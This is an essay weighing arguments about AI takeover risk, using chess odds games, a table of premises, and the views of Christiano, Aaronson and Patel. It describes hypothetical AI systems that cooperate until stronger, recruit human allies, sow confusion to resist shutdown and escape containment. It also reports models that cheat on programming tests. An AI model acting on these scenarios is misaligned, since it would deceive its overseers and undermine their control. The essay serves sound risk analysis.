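The first result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the next two from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the last from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

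Chess ratings show how much the extra time helped people. A player who is d points stronger than the opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the long games at rook odds, Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent, counting draws as half. That score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above its opponents' average of 2166, or 2321, which is the level of a strong master but below that of a grandmaster. In the fast games its equivalent rating was 2909, higher than any person's. Leela played quickly in both, so most of the difference of almost 600 rating points came from giving people more time to think.

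The analogy therefore supports both sides. A superhuman player can overcome a much larger disadvantage than titotal's experiment suggested, especially if its developers have trained it to exploit human mistakes and its opponents are short of time. But strong players with plenty of time can still win if their advantage is large enough, though those who won at rook odds in Jerusalem all had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent by Stockfish's measure.

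Chess differs from a struggle for power in ways that weaken the comparison. People would begin with a far larger advantage than an extra queen, since they control the armies, the power stations and the buildings where AI systems run. But titotal notes that hidden information and betrayal, which chess lacks, favour the more intelligent side. An outnumbered machine could hide the conflict by cooperating until its position improved, and it could persuade some of its opponents to change sides.

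People in the real world can also change the rules when they are losing, which a chess player can't do. One LessWrong commenter thought institutions would be easy to bring down and cited Operation Bernhard, the German plan to forge British banknotes during the Second World War. Another replied that the authorities could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued a more secure note.

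### What a takeover argument needs

The argument that AI could take power from people depends on several assumptions about AI, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Premise | Effect of the record | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out long plans | Strengthened | The 41-day work on the Riemann hypothesis, though a mathematician chose the direction and Lean checked the result |
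| AI can act well under uncertainty | Slightly strengthened | Poker and city driving; forecasting was still below the best human level in late 2025 |
| AI can influence people | Strengthened for people who are paying attention | Large effects in experiments, much smaller ones in everyday use |
| AI can obtain physical means | Weakened for robots in the near term | Unreliable household robots; hacking or hired people could partly replace them |
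| AI will have goals that conflict with people's | Strengthened for cheating, left alone for a lasting wish for power | Models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved elsewhere |

If a takeover requires all five premises to be true, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. For illustration, five premises at 70 per cent each give about 17 per cent, and five at 90 per cent give about 59 per cent. The calculation would underestimate the probability of a takeover if one ability can replace another, for example if an AI could persuade people to provide the physical means.

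### When the score is not the goal

In chess, a program that wins has done exactly what its developers wanted, so the score and the goal are the same. Sceptics of AI risk who say that formal domains are special argue that nobody can write down such a score for the open world. This premise also supports the case for worrying. If it is true, developers who train a system there by trial and error have to use an imperfect score, and training will reward whatever raises it, including things nobody wanted.

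Pedro Domingos gave Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people, and withdrew it within a day. Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay discovered that "the best way to maximize engagement is to spew out racist insults". This simplifies what happened, because users set out to make Tay offensive and it repeated some of their insults on request. The episode shows that "engage people" was a poor description of what Microsoft wanted, but it is weak evidence that a machine learned to pursue a score. Models that cheat on programming tests are much better evidence of that.

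Many imperfect scores can still make a system more competent. A rubric, for example, can make a model better at answering medical questions while also rewarding it for padding its answers. This weakens the sceptical argument that without a good score, a system will never become competent enough to be dangerous.

Barak and Edelman offered a different reassurance, that a system trained on short tasks will not sacrifice one task to do better on later ones. Their example was a language model that could write "blah" over and over. Suppose each word of ordinary text adds 2 to the model's penalty, while each of the first ten repetitions of "blah" adds 5 and each later one, by then easy to predict, adds 0.01. Over 100 words, the penalty would be 200 for ordinary text and only about 51 for "blah". A model that planned ahead to reduce its total penalty would choose "blah", but GPT-3 didn't, because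 its developers had trained it to predict each word of human writing separately.

The example is correct for next-word prediction. But developers now also reward models for the final result of long tasks, so training can favour an early sacrifice that improves that result. Barak and Edelman expected this kind of training to be difficult. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a random attempt gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Models that start with broad knowledge hit dead ends far less often than random attempts do, so developers have been able to train them on longer tasks than this calculation suggests. Barak and Edelman also thought that standard techniques would probably stop systems from exploiting flaws in how they are scored, but four years later developers still haven't solved that problem.

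### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models from human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

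An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a second estimate, a one in three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Together, the two figures imply that an AI this powerful would have about a 30 per cent chance of taking over.

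Christiano also answered the argument about formal domains directly. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying such a system could "recruit human allies" and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

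The sceptical arguments apply to this scenario too. Recruited allies would have to stay loyal for months while others tried to change their minds, and the effects in the persuasion experiments mostly faded within that time. The system would also depend on electricity and computers that people could cut off. Christiano's strongest point is that confusion might keep people from acting in time, much as a fast clock helps Leela. But he is describing a possible course of events that no experiment has tested.

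His estimate will also be hard to test. He gives a 90 per cent chance that 2027 will pass without a takeover, while a confident sceptic might give 99.9 per cent. If no takeover happens, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.11 in the sceptic's favour, so the outcome would barely count against his estimate.

He expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution, which would make people depend on the systems they are trying to control.

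### Aaronson's warning signs

Scott Aaronson thinks that sceptics should have changed their minds already. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier, he and other cautious computer scientists would have called it wildly implausible that AI would take over without warning. They would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents were escaping from containment and working together to hack websites, and machines were solving great mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems.

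Aaronson was writing after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July and just after its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He compares sceptics who now ask for a further sign to people playing a shell game. He describes his own position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for what has happened since, and says that he was wrong and Yudkowsky right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

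His statement of the old position is a reconstruction, not a dated quotation, so it can't show what any particular sceptic promised. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who did reason that way. How much such a person should update depends on how likely the signs were without a coming takeover. Suppose someone gave a takeover a 5 per cent chance and thought the signs would almost certainly come first, with a probability of 95 per cent:

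| Chance of seeing the signs anyway | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a takeover after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 5.3% |

A sceptic who once thought the signs were almost impossible without a takeover belongs in the first row. To move to the last row now, the sceptic would need to give a reason and admit that the earlier view was mistaken.

Dwarkesh Patel had given the best reason in May, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, where he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Physicists don't run the world, and an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. On this view, Aaronson's signs show that machines can solve problems, which is only part of what a takeover requires.

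Patel's readers made two good objections. The first is that intelligence can be a major source of power even though other traits matter too. The second is that an AI system can copy itself and share what it learns, so it may not need to win anyone's trust to create a large organisation. Patel expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, so his answer to the takeover argument doesn't imply that people will keep their power.

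Sceptics who adopt his answer can avoid shifting their criteria later by stating now which sign they would accept next. It should be a sign of power rather than problem-solving, such as an AI system that keeps control of money, computers or an organisation while its owners try to take them back.
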